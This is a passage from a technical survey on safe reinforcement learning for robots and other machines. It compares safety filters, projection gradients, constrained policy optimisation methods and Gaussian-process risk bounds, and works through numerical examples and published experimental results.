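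The columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space of the active constraints, meaning the directions in which the executed action can move while staying on the boundary. H is the identity matrix plus a term for the boundary's curvature. If no constraint is active, M is the identity and has no effect.

For a flat boundary, M reduces to NNᵀ, the matrix in Rosen's 1960 method, applied here to actions instead of parameters. On a curved boundary, M also rescales the movement. If the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the output is a distance of 2 from its centre, a small sideways change in the output moves the executed action half as far.

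Leaving out M biases the gradient. Suppose the cart's policy is to push with θ newtons, and two states occur equally often. Near the wall, the best push would be 6 newtons, but the filter allows only 3. Far from the wall, the best push is 4 newtons, and the filter sets no limit. If the loss in each state is the squared difference from the best push, the right choice is θ = 4, because the filter reduces the push to 3 newtons near the wall.

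The naive gradient does not account for this. Near the wall, pushing harder than 3 newtons would reduce the loss, so the gradient keeps raising θ even though the executed push cannot change. The contributions from the two states cancel only at θ = 7. The filter still applies 3 newtons near the wall, but in the other state the cart now pushes with 7 newtons when it should use 4, and the total loss is 18 instead of 9. Critics of projection are right about this case, and the extra loss comes from the state where the filter never intervened.

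Gros and colleagues do not show how much performance is lost in practice. Their only simulation used a corrected gradient on a two-dimensional system and did not compare it with an uncorrected learner.

### When the correct gradient is zero

With only one action dimension, an active limit leaves no direction to move in, so N and M are both zero. The correct gradient is therefore zero wherever the filter clips.

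Suppose the policy outputs θ = 5 newtons, the limit is 3, and the best push is 1. The cart executes 3 newtons and incurs a squared loss of 4. The executed push is min(θ, 3), so changing θ slightly has no effect and the correct gradient is zero. A learner that follows this gradient stays at 5 forever, although a much better safe action is available. The naive gradient is biased, but here it is −4, so a learner using it with a step size of 0.1 brings θ down to the limit in five steps and then on towards the optimum of 1.

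Exploration noise helps. For a noisy policy, the filter projects each sampled action, and Gros and colleagues show that the correct gradient is

∇J = E[∇log π(a|s) · A(s, ā)].

The log-probability is computed for the action the policy sampled, but the advantage is computed for the action the machine executed. If the policy outputs 5 newtons with noise of standard deviation 1, about 2.3% of samples fall below 3 newtons, where the cart does better. The gradient is then about −0.07, which is enough to escape eventually but only about a fiftieth of the naive slope.

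The formula also resolves part of the dispute. A learner that treats the filter as part of the environment, with no information about how it works, already computes this gradient if it records the sampled action rather than the executed one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, prove that for noisy policies whose critic predicts the value of states, the parameter updates are identical whether the filter counts as part of the policy or the environment. Their proof does not cover algorithms with further modifications, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits the size of each policy update.

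For policies without noise, the two views do differ. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the problem in both to action aliasing, where many unsafe actions lead to the same safe one. If the filter is treated as part of the policy, the derivative through the filter is zero in the direction toward the boundary. If it is treated as part of the environment, a perfect critic assigns the same value to all the aliased actions, so its slope across them is zero. An imperfect critic can do better because it tends to smooth its values across the boundary. In their example of a quadrotor in one fixed state, neither version reached the best safe action in 50 updates, while a learner without a filter did. In their full experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy.

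### Penalties and moves inside the safe set

The usual remedy is to penalise the distance between the proposed and executed actions with a term w‖a − ā‖². With w = 1, the slope at an output of 5 newtons is now −4, which pushes the output back towards the limit of 3 newtons. But the penalty shrinks to zero as the output nears the limit, so exact gradient steps approach the limit without crossing it. Markgraf and colleagues show a navigation example in which the effect of a penalty in the policy's loss stops at the boundary in this way. Noise or a slightly smooth critic can move the output across the limit.

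A penalty also changes the objective. In the example with two states, setting w = 1 moves the solution from 4 newtons to 3.5 and raises the total loss from 9 to 9.25. This error is far smaller than the naive gradient's, but someone has to choose w. With good adjustments of this kind, learners with the filter inside the policy matched or beat learners with the filter in the environment on a range of tasks.

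Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, avoid differentiating through the filter altogether. Their method has three steps for each state:

1. Project the policy's output to get a safe action, and ask the critic for its slope there.
2. Find the safe action that lies furthest in the direction of that slope, and move a small fraction of the way towards it. This is the Frank–Wolfe method, an optimisation technique from 1956.
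3. Train the policy to output the resulting action, as in ordinary regression.

If the cart's safe forces run from −10 to 3 newtons, the slope of −4 at 3 newtons points towards the lower limit of −10. Moving 5% of the way from 3 to −10 gives a target of 2.35 newtons. Regression then pulls the learner's output of 5 newtons down towards that target, so the learner can leave the plateau.

They compared this with three other ways of using the same underlying algorithm, DDPG, whose policy has no noise of its own. One task set data rates in a communication network with limited links. The other two limited the torques of a robot arm (Reacher) and the total power of a running robot (HalfCheetah). These are the average returns at the end of training, over five runs:

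| Method | Network | Reacher | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe | 13,771 | −4.76 | 6,513 |
| Projection, ignored by the gradient | 1,514 | −11.15 | 2,747 |
| Projection with a penalty | 9,010 | −8.66 | 3,065 |
| Differentiating through the projection | 1,668 | −7.25 | 1,399 |

Every method executed only actions that met the limits, so the methods differed only in learning. Differentiating through the projection did better than ignoring it on Reacher, but did worst of the four methods on HalfCheetah. A policy trained this way hardly learned in a bike-sharing simulation, where Lin and colleagues measured gradients that were close to zero before the projection and clearly non-zero after it. So following an unbiased gradient can work poorly when the policy starts far outside the safe set.

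Projection works well if it preserves more information about the original policy. In *Constraint-Space Projection Direct Policy Search*, Akrour, Peters and Neumann require a policy to keep a minimum amount of randomness, for exploration rather than safety. If a policy has too little, they mix it with a uniform choice among all actions, and different policies generally remain different after mixing. On 50 small random problems, following the gradient through this mapping ended within a KL divergence of 10⁻⁷ of the true optimum. Taking an ordinary gradient step and then applying the mapping ended at a divergence of about 0.016, because the mapping does not return the closest permitted policy.

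### Filters built from a learned model

A filter must predict what an action will do. One common design uses a control barrier function, which is positive at safe states, and permits only actions that keep the function's value from falling too quickly. Cheng, Orosz and others combined such filters with reinforcement learning in 2019. Mestres and colleagues accept that these filters can make the controlled machine safe, but object that the filters don't directly address how to find the best policy under the constraint.

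If the dynamics are unknown, a Gaussian process can supply the prediction and a margin for its uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts the cart's next position with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the filter keeps a margin of two standard deviations. The largest safe push then falls from 3 newtons to 1.9. The limit rises again as data accumulate. The filter therefore changes during training, and the same policy output has different results from one week to the next.

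*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, by Goodall and Belardinelli, uses a GP to check each action before it is taken. The program predicts the states that would follow from one step of the learned policy and then up to N steps of a simple backup controller. If those states, with their uncertainty, stay safe and end in a region that the backup controller never leaves, the program takes the learned policy's action. Otherwise, it replaces the whole action with the backup controller's, rather than clipping it.

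The policy trains inside the GP model without the shield, on short simulated runs that give no further reward after an unsafe state. Critics object to this arrangement because the policy being optimised is not the one the machine runs. At the end of training, the learned policy was still unsafe on its own, and the shield prevented the violations.

The shield's effect on reward varied widely. On a hill-climbing car, the shielded learner earned 91, compared with −30 for CPO. On a cart-pole that had to reach a target speed, it earned 31, compared with 152 for CPO, though CPO was safe only 98% of the time. On a hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for not falling, but the learned policy had no influence on its actions. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the small region in which they could verify it.

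In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) deal with the changing filter more directly. They learn the constraint from data, using a neural network that predicts the mean and spread of future violations. They add a slack variable μ to a constraint k(s) ≤ 0, so that k(s) + μ = 0 defines a surface called the constraint manifold. The policy chooses a movement along this surface, and a formula converts that movement into an action for the robot.

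Near the limit, this conversion shrinks movements smoothly, whereas a filter would cut them off. For one force and one constraint, suppose k changes by one unit per unit of force and the slack's own rate is proportional to μ. A small change in the policy's output then changes the executed force by μ/√(1 + μ²) times as much, a factor of 0.71 at a slack of 1 and 0.10 at a slack of 0.1. The gradient becomes small near the limit but reaches zero only when no slack is left.

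Each update of the learned constraint changes how the policy's outputs are converted into executed actions, so a critic trained on those outputs would become out of date. Günster and colleagues instead train the critic on the executed actions, whose effects don't depend on the constraint, and differentiate through the conversion. The resulting gradient has the same three factors as Gros and colleagues' corrected gradient. In Günster and colleagues' experiments, the method was safer during training than the alternatives. It learned more slowly than they did where the best policy was well inside the limits, and faster where reward and safety conflicted.

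### Multipliers, barriers and gradient flow

Three other approaches avoid projecting the result of a step. Like CPO and PCPO, they adjust policy parameters subject to a limit on expected cost. Their behavior can be compared on a toy problem in which a single parameter θ starts at 2 and increases in very small steps, with reward θ and the limit θ ≤ 3.

*Lagrangian, or primal-dual, methods* subtract λ(θ − 3) from the reward and raise the multiplier λ while θ exceeds the limit of 3. If λ starts at zero and θ and λ change at the same rate, θ passes 3 before any penalty applies, reaches 4, and then swings between 2 and 4 indefinitely. Some curvature in the reward would damp the swings but would not prevent the first overshoot.

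*Log-barrier methods* add (1/t) log(3 − θ) to the reward, a term that falls without bound as θ approaches the limit of 3. The search stops at 3 − 1/t, which is 2.9 when t = 10, and never breaks the limit. However, it must start from a safe policy, and a step that is too long lands where the logarithm is undefined. Mestres and colleagues note that Interior-Point Policy Optimization, a 2020 method of this kind, has no formal guarantee of convergence.

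*Safe gradient flow* is the update behind the anytime-safe methods described earlier. Its direction ξ is the closest one to the reward gradient that satisfies

αV + ∇Vᵀξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where V is the excess over the limit. With α = β = 1, the toy search moves at a rate of 0.73 from θ = 2, at 0.10 from 2.9, and stops at 3. From an unsafe start at 3.4, it moves back at a rate of 0.55.

Ordinary projection would also go straight to 3 and stay there, but only if the location of the limit is known. The other methods need only the constraint's current value and, for their updates, its gradient. Mestres and colleagues show that each update in safe gradient flow is a Lagrangian step with the multiplier and step size recalculated each time.

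In 2025 they compared these methods on a simulated robot that had to reach a target among five obstacles. In the first version, the learner set the robot's velocity directly. In the second, the robot had to steer, and its initial policy was usually unsafe. The table gives the final return and the share of policies during training that met the constraint, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Direct velocity | Steering |
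|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, λ starts at 0 | −53.0 / 26.7% | −60.5 / 2.2% |
| Lagrangian, λ starts at 4 | −55.5 / 85.4% | −60.7 / 83.3% |
| CPO | −41.3 / 99.9% | −61.5 / 99.7% |
| Safe gradient flow | −40.0 / 100.0% | −48.0 / 99.8% |

The low shares for the Lagrangian method, and their dependence on the initial value of λ, are consistent with the toy problem. Its returns are weaker evidence because its step size was 0.001, compared with 0.5 and 0.1 for safe gradient flow, so it may have had too little time to learn. CPO was almost as safe as safe gradient flow in both versions, and the comparison included no log-barrier method. On the 2026 humanoid squatting task, safe gradient flow was safer than a Lagrangian version of PPO, with very similar reward.

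### Rates of convergence

The problem is not convex, so the guarantees concern KKT points, which are feasible points where no small permitted change to the policy improves the reward to first order. Such a point can still be far from the best policy.

For the Frank–Wolfe method, Lin and colleagues prove that a measure of the distance from a stationary point falls at least as fast as 1/√T after T rounds, and that no update makes the policy worse. They assume finitely many states, a separate stored action for each state, a smooth reward, smooth transitions and an exact Q-function. The bound on the squared measure contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million when γ = 0.99. The proof doesn't extend to their neural-network version.

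The 2026 analysis by Mestres and colleagues covers general policies and the biased estimates that practical algorithms use. If R(θ) is the safe-gradient-flow direction, which is zero at a KKT point, then after K updates with step size h,

average of E‖R(θ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(hK) + 2Gε + ε².

Here Δ measures how far the starting point is from the best possible value, G bounds the gradients, and ε combines the bias of the estimates with their sampling error. The first term falls as 1/K, which matches the rate from Lin and colleagues once both measures are squared. The other two terms do not depend on K, so the bound cannot fall below their sum. With G = 1 and ε = 0.1, that sum is 0.21, and halving ε reduces it to about 0.10. More episodes reduce the sampling error but not the bias.

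The theorem assumes that the parameters stay in a bounded convex set, that the gradients change smoothly, that the step size is small, and that some direction always satisfies the safety condition with a margin. It still improves on *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, whose convergence result required the estimated update to approach the true one with probability one.

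Safety during training has a separate bound, which requires many episodes. For a policy with 1,000 parameters, gradient samples no larger than 1 in each component, and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 3.6 million episodes per update to cover 1,000 updates with 95% probability. Mestres and colleagues used far fewer, and say the guarantee is loose compared with the safety they observed. In the 2025 navigation task, fewer than 0.4% of policies were unsafe even with 10 episodes per update.

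### What is still open

A filter does not by itself prevent a search from finding the best safe policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment, so a perfect search would do equally well either way. Lost reward must then come from an imperfect search or from a filter that forbids too much. The hopping robot clearly lost reward because its filter forbade too much, and no correction to the gradient would have helped it.

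Most experiments cannot separate the two causes, because nobody knows the best return that the filter allows. An exception is the smallest bike-sharing problem in Lin and colleagues' work, which had three stations and 90 bikes, so they could calculate the optimal policy. Frank–Wolfe came close to that policy much sooner than projection did, with or without a penalty, which suggests that the search was the cause. But the policy was a table with a separate action for every state, so the experiment could not show the harm that a biased gradient does through shared parameters.

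The cart would be a good test for that because, with two gains, a computer can find the best filtered policy by brute force. An experimenter could keep the filter fixed, vary the gradient (naive, corrected, penalised or Frank–Wolfe), and place the task's optimum inside the limit, on it, or well beyond it. The examples above suggest the corrected gradient should do best when the optimum is beyond the limit in some states, and should stall when the policy starts outside and the optimum is inside. If the methods differed little on noisy policies, most of the dispute would apply only to policies without noise.

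There is no convergence theorem for filters built on a Gaussian process (GP). The convergence results above assume a fixed constraint, but a GP filter changes with every new batch of data. A proof would have to bound how much the filter can still change late in training and show that the policy adapts quickly enough to those changes.

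## Can a Gaussian process's risk estimate be trusted?

A safety filter or safety check built on a Gaussian process (GP) works only if the predicted risk is roughly right. Two kinds of error can make it wrong. *Propagation error* comes from feeding each uncertain prediction into the next over many steps, so that the calculated risk differs from the risk the model implies. *Model error* is the difference between the model and the real machine, and more careful calculation cannot remove it. SafePen's swimming robot had about three times as many unsafe steps as its check should have allowed, but the experiment could not separate the two causes.

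### How moment matching loses trajectories

PILCO and SafePen both use moment matching to keep the predicted state Gaussian at every step. Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, constructed a system that defeats it. The state is a single number x, and one step takes it to

h(x) = sign(x) · x⁴ if |x| < 1, and h(x) = x otherwise.

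Inside the interval, the state quickly shrinks to zero. For example, 0.9 becomes 0.66, then 0.19, then 0.001. A state that starts outside the interval never moves.

Suppose the starting state is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.6. About 20% of trajectories then start outside the interval and stay there. If we apply moment matching to h itself, with no uncertainty about the function, the predicted variance collapses:

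| Step | Variance by moment matching | True variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 0.39 |

The first step is exact. The true distribution now has a clump near zero and two tails beyond ±1, and the matching Gaussian puts some of the tails' probability back inside that interval. The next step shrinks that probability towards zero, although the trajectories it represented are stuck outside. By step 5, the prediction puts x within about 0.01 of zero, while one trajectory in five is still beyond ±1.

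Polymenakos and colleagues trained a GP on data from this system and raised the initial variance from 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.1, fewer than 0.2% of trajectories start outside the interval, so the error has little effect. Moment matching missed more of the trajectories as the variance grew.

SafePen multiplies the safety probabilities of all the steps, which gives some protection. If the safe set is |x| < 1, the product over steps 1 to 5 is 0.81, close to the true 0.80, because the early predictions still reflect the risk. But if a requirement applies only from step 4 onwards, for instance that the state must have settled by then, the model would rate it as almost certain to be met, even though it would fail in a fifth of episodes.

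### Intervals that hold at every step

Polymenakos and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a region that provably contains most of the model's trajectories. Let x̂ₜ be any fixed prediction of the state, such as the mean from moment matching. Let eₜ be the distance between x̂ₜ and the state the GP's trajectory reaches, adding up the absolute differences in all the state variables. Let Iₜ be the region within a distance Kₜ of x̂ₜ. Their Theorem 1 states that, for any positive thresholds Kₜ and Kₜ₊₁,

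Pr(eₜ₊₁ > Kₜ₊₁) ≤ Pr(sup |x̂ₜ₊₁ − f(x, uₜ)| > Kₜ₊₁) · Pr(eₜ ≤ Kₜ) + Pr(eₜ > Kₜ),

where f is the GP's model of one step, uₜ is the control, and the supremum (the largest value) runs over all x in Iₜ.

If the state was inside Iₜ, the next state is no further from its prediction than it would be after starting at the worst point of Iₜ. If the state had already left Iₜ, the bound treats the trajectory as lost. The recursion starts from the known distribution of the initial state.

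Corollary 1 turns this into a test. For a chosen tolerance ε, the test uses the smallest thresholds K₀, …, K_H that keep Pr(eₜ > Kₜ) below ε at every step. At each step, the state then lies in Iₜ with probability above 1 − ε. A policy passes if every region Iₜ lies inside the safe set.

The difficult part is bounding the largest deviation of a random function over a whole region. The program needs the highest variance in the region, the largest gap between the GP's mean and x̂ₜ₊₁, and a limit on how quickly the function varies. It finds the extremes by repeatedly splitting the region into smaller boxes and discarding boxes that cannot contain an extreme. In the worst case, computation time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each axis into ten pieces gives 1,000 boxes for three variables and 100 million for the swimmer's eight.

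Polymenakos therefore proposes using the bound only in SafePen's final safety check. The search would still use moment matching, since it evaluates each candidate policy 50 to 100 times and needs exact gradients, which the bound doesn't supply. The experiments tested the bound but not a complete learner that uses it.

### A mountain car and five small systems

The mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly must first back up the opposite slope. Polymenakos and colleagues trained a GP on 500 random actions and computed 90% bounds for a sequence of five further actions. They then ran 1,000 trajectories on the simulated car itself, and 91.6% stayed within the bounds.

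The bounds widened quickly, from ±0.02 to ±0.225 for position and from ±0.02 to ±0.595 for velocity. The highest speed the model predicted was 0.53, so by the end the bound barely restricted the velocity.

The other tests used five linear or quadratic systems with one to three state variables, each with a feedback controller and a GP trained on 300 data points. At a 10% tolerance, 3.5% to 9.6% of transitions fell outside the bounds. For one unstable linear system, the interval widened from 0.165 to 0.186 without control and narrowed slightly with a stabilising controller. For a quadratic system with a controller trained by PILCO, the interval for one variable shrank from 0.165 to 0.005. The bound can therefore tighten when a controller pulls the state back.

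These rates are within the tolerance, but they are per transition, not per episode. Over five transitions, a 9.6% rate could mean that 9.6% of episodes break the bounds at every transition or, if violations are independent, that about 40% break them at least once.

The corollary has the same weakness, because it covers each step separately. Over six steps at 90% each, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 60%, so the union bound guarantees only 40% for the whole episode. The argument behind the theorem supports a better figure, but deriving it requires examining how the steps depend on each other.

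### Making the same mistake at every step

Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, examine PILCO's assumption that a model's errors at successive steps are independent. In one of their examples,

xₖ₊₁ = 0.95xₖ + θ + wₖ,

where wₖ is fresh noise with standard deviation 1 and θ is an unknown offset. Suppose θ also has a standard deviation of 1. If we wrongly draw a new θ at every step, the state's standard deviation settles at about 4.5. With one constant θ, it settles at about 20.

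They offer three remedies. The most accurate samples a trajectory one step at a time, treating each sampled step as a new observation before drawing the next. The computation grows with the cube of the episode's length, so doubling the length takes eight times the work. The second needs less computation because it approximates the GP with a finite sum of simple functions and draws one complete function for each trajectory. In their small examples, ten such functions gave almost the same results as exact sampling, but real applications may need hundreds or thousands. The third linearises the model around the predicted path. It worked almost perfectly when the uncertain term was a constant offset, but poorly when that term multiplied the state.

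*The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) extends the criticism to continuous-time models and proposes a piecewise linear approximation to address it. Sampling still takes a lot of computation, though. According to the survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), sampling whole trajectories suffers from the curse of dimensionality, particularly over long horizons.

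Hewing and colleagues list the theorem of Polymenakos and colleagues among the analyses that assume independence. The assumption enters through the factor Pr(eₜ ≤ Kₜ). A trajectory that has stayed close to its prediction so far is evidence about f, so multiplying the two probabilities isn't justified.

A small change fixes this. A trajectory can leave its regions only if it starts outside I₀ or if f exceeds the next threshold somewhere in one of the regions. The chance of leaving at any step is therefore at most the sum of these events' probabilities, even if the events are strongly dependent. If the thresholds come from the published recursion with a 10% tolerance, this sum is at most 10.5%. The model's whole trajectory then stays inside its regions with a probability of at least 89%, compared with 40% from the union bound. Propagation error is therefore largely solved for systems with few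 state variables, though this takes more computation.

### Is the machine a sample from the model?

The guarantee so far applies only to the model's trajectories. To extend it to a real machine, Polymenakos and colleagues assume that the machine's true dynamics are a random sample from the GP and that the GP's kernel is correct. In their experiments, they fitted the kernel's settings to the data.

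This makes the probability hard to interpret. A 90% guarantee holds on average over all the machines that are plausible under the GP, so it may not hold for the particular cart on the rail, whose friction and mass are fixed.

The main alternative treats the true function as fixed and unknown, so that the only randomness is in the measurement noise. It then needs some other way to exclude functions that behave wildly between the data points, and the usual choice is a limit on the function's norm in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). This is the space of functions built from weighted copies of the kernel. For a function f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), the norm is

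‖f‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)),

and limits of such functions complete the space.

The norm is large if the function takes large values or changes abruptly relative to the kernel's length scale. With the unit squared-exponential kernel, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over a distance of 3 must have a norm of at least 1.4. This minimum rises to 2.3 if the function falls over a distance of 1, and to 20 over a distance of 0.1.

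In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) analysed both the assumption that the function is drawn from a GP and the assumption that it has a bounded RKHS norm, and pointed out that neither implies the other. With the usual smooth kernels, a function drawn from a GP has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, because random draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS. A designer therefore has to choose between the two kinds of guarantee.

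### How the interval depends on the limit

If ‖f‖ is at most B, the true function lies within

m(x) ± βs(x)

at every input simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here m and s are the GP's mean and standard deviation, and the multiplier β depends on B. The early formulas for β were very cautious. The one from Srinivas and colleagues contains the term 300γ log³(t/δ), where t is the number of observations and γ measures how much they could reveal about the function. With t = 10, δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, the interval is more than 200 standard deviations wide on each side.

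Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, derived a much smaller multiplier by calculating it from the recorded data. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a close relative,

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where R limits the spread of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the GP assumes, and K is the kernel matrix of the data. (The printed formula omits a square root of the determinant, which the next line of the paper restores.)

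The earlier one-observation example, y = 1 at x = 0, shows what this means. Let R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. At x = 1, the GP's mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.8:

| Source of β | β | Interval at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by habit | 2 | 0.6 ± 1.6 |
| Limit B = 1 | 4.3 | 0.6 ± 3.4 |
| Limit B = 2.5 | 5.8 | 0.6 ± 4.6 |
| Limit B = 10 | 13.3 | 0.6 ± 10.6 |

Each extra unit of B adds one standard deviation to each side of the interval.

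A band that holds at every input at once also accounts for propagation error. Suppose a controller halves the cart's position error at every step, and the model's standard deviation is 1 centimetre everywhere. If the true function is inside the band, the error after each step is at most half the previous error plus β centimetres, so it settles at no more than 2β centimetres. With β = 2, the cart stays within 4 centimetres of the target. With β = 13.3, the bound is 27 centimetres, which is more than the 20 centimetres to the wall, so whether the controller passes depends on the value of B.

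In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) use intervals on whole predicted trajectories in this way. At every step, their controller plans a short sequence of actions for which every state within the intervals is safe and the final states lie in a set from which a safe action is always available. They tested it on a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole. Polymenakos and colleagues object that the constants in such bounds are very difficult to compute in practice.

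Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, proved a guarantee of the same kind for a learner that gradually enlarges the region from which its policy can recover. In theory, their multiplier is

β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σ limits the noise. In the experiment, they set β to 2 because the theoretical intervals were too conservative for efficient learning. They acknowledge that this makes the safety condition probable at each state separately, but not at all states together. The neural-network policy improved on a simulated pendulum without ever letting it fall. That is a good practical result, but the theorem does not explain it.

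### A limit that nobody knows

In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues tested how much the common practice of fixing β matters. They generated 100 functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the function left the band at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets on average. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate ranged from near 0% for some functions to near 100% for others.

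They then ran SafeOpt, the method that tries only policies with an acceptable lower bound, 10,000 times on one such function:

| Setting | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated β, true norm, δ = 0.01 | 0 |
| Calculated β, norm understated as 2.5, δ = 0.01 | 1,338 |

At δ = 0.01, the guarantee allows at most 100 unsafe runs. The correct formula was safe when it used the correct norm, but underestimating the norm caused more than thirteen times the allowed number of unsafe runs.

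Nobody has a reliable way to supply the correct norm. Mathematicians can describe it in several ways, such as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case where an engineer has turned knowledge of a machine into an upper limit on the norm. A very high guess makes the intervals so wide that SafeOpt cannot certify any new policy. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), their shorter paper for control engineers, concludes that SafeOpt-type methods cannot currently ensure safety in practice while they depend on this limit.

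Measurements can show that B, the assumed bound on the function's norm, is too small, but they can't show that it is large enough. For example, two exact readings of 1 and −1 at a distance of 3 prove that the norm is at least 1.4, but the function could have a sharp spike between them and a norm of 1,000. Srinivas and colleagues suggest starting with a guess for B and doubling it when necessary. That works if a low guess only reduces reward, but on a real machine, a crash may be what shows that the guess was too low.

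Users of fixed multipliers can reply that their robots have mostly operated safely. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a fixed multiplier can be a useful heuristic, and that a different kind of method suits machines that can survive a few failures. They object to using one where no failure is acceptable, because the user then cannot tune β by trial and error. SafePen falls between these cases. It permits a 10% risk in each episode, so it needs an estimate that is right on average more than it needs a band that almost never fails.

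### The wrong kernel

The RKHS norm also depends on the kernel, particularly its length-scale, the distance over which outputs stay similar. In their 2021 paper, Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions with a length-scale of 0.2 and fitted GPs with a length-scale of 0.5. Six of the functions left the band more often than permitted at δ = 0.01, and thirteen did at δ = 0.0001. A GP with too long a length-scale smooths over real changes and understates the uncertainty in its predictions.

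The result also depends on how researchers generate the test functions. When Fiedler and colleagues repeated the test with simple sums of kernels, a common choice, no function left the band too often. A method could easily pass such a test and then fail on a machine whose behavior is unlike those functions.

Assuming too short a length-scale is safer. The paper states that the bound then holds without any change, and in its experiment, with a true length-scale of 0.5 and an assumed one of 0.2, the band never failed. But the statement needs a correction. The same function has a larger norm under the shorter length-scale, by a factor of up to

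(true length-scale / assumed length-scale)^(d/2)

for d inputs. In this experiment the factor is at most 1.6, which the band's spare width evidently covered. With six inputs it could be almost 16, and B would have to grow accordingly.

Fiedler and colleagues also give a bound that remains valid if the assumed kernel differs from the true one by at most a known amount. The resulting band contained every test function in every repetition, but it was about 95 units wide on average. They describe this as "some conservatism", which understates it. A function with a norm of 2, like the ones they plot, cannot exceed 2 in absolute value, so a band that wide gives no information.

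### Repairs since 2024

Three lines of work try to remove the need for a known norm. One is LoSBO, the Lipschitz-only version of SafeOpt (Fiedler et al., 2024). It uses limits on the noise and on the rate of change, L, to determine which policies are safe, and uses the GP only to choose which of those to try next. A wrong kernel or a poor β can slow the search but cannot cause an unsafe trial. If the two limits are correct, safety is certain rather than probable. SafeOpt's proof that the search finds a good policy no longer applies, although LoSBO searched well in the paper's experiments.

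*PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data during the search. The related *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that its algorithm is safe with high probability. Earlier work had given statistical guarantees only for the estimate. The 2025 paper criticizes LoSBO for replacing the unknown norm with two quantities that users also rarely know, L and the noise limit, and argues that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm.

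The objection is fair, but L is less obscure than a norm bound. An engineer can derive L from physics or a good simulator, as we did for the cart's distance from the wall, and can explain what it means. Estimating a norm from data always requires a further assumption about the function, because a finite set of measurements can't rule out a spike between them. LoSBO's assumptions are therefore easier to defend for a machine with a reasonable physical model, but without one, neither method's assumptions have a secure basis.

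For large data sets, programs often replace the GP with an approximation that takes less computation. The approximation adds another error, which the usual bounds ignore. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) derives a band that includes this error and calculates the band from the observed data, so a controller can tighten it as more data arrive.

### Checking the estimate on one machine

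For a given machine and policy, propagation error is fairly easy to check before the machine moves. The program can draw several thousand complete functions from the GP, simulate the policy under each, and count how many episodes are safe. If moment matching gives a safety probability of 95% but only 80% of the simulated episodes are safe, the safety check is unreliable and should use the sampled figure instead.

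Detecting model error requires new data from the machine. The simplest test is to run a policy repeatedly and compare the number of violations with the prediction. At 95% confidence, 30 trials without a violation, like the quadrotor's, only rule out a risk above about 10%. Showing that the risk is below 1% takes 299 independent trials without a violation. PILCO learned to control a real pendulum in a handful of trials, so such a test could take far longer than the learning.

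It would also cover only the policy tested, and SafePen usually changes its policy after every episode. A learner could instead pool the results of many policies and check whether those with a predicted risk of 5% fail about 5% of the time. But the pool would contain only policies whose predicted risk was acceptable. The search looks for policies with high predicted reward and safety, so if the model overestimates the reward or safety of a manoeuvre, the search is likely to select a policy that uses it. The model's accuracy on past policies is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the next one.

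Comparing predictions with recorded data can reveal a bad model with little effort, particularly if the recordings include states close to the danger. If a cart has always stopped well short of the wall, its recordings include no such states. For the last few centimetres, the designer needs a physical fact that doesn't come from the GP, such as the motor's maximum braking force, which limits how fast the cart can be moving and still stop in time.

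## How far do the methods scale?

The guarantees described so far are easiest to defend on small systems. Thomas and colleagues projected two gains for a balancing robot, and SafePen's hardest task had eight state variables. A neural-network policy can have a million parameters and learn from millions of steps. Programs can handle problems of that size only by replacing exact calculations with approximations that the theorems don't allow for, and researchers disagree about how much of each guarantee still holds.

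### What an exact Gaussian process costs

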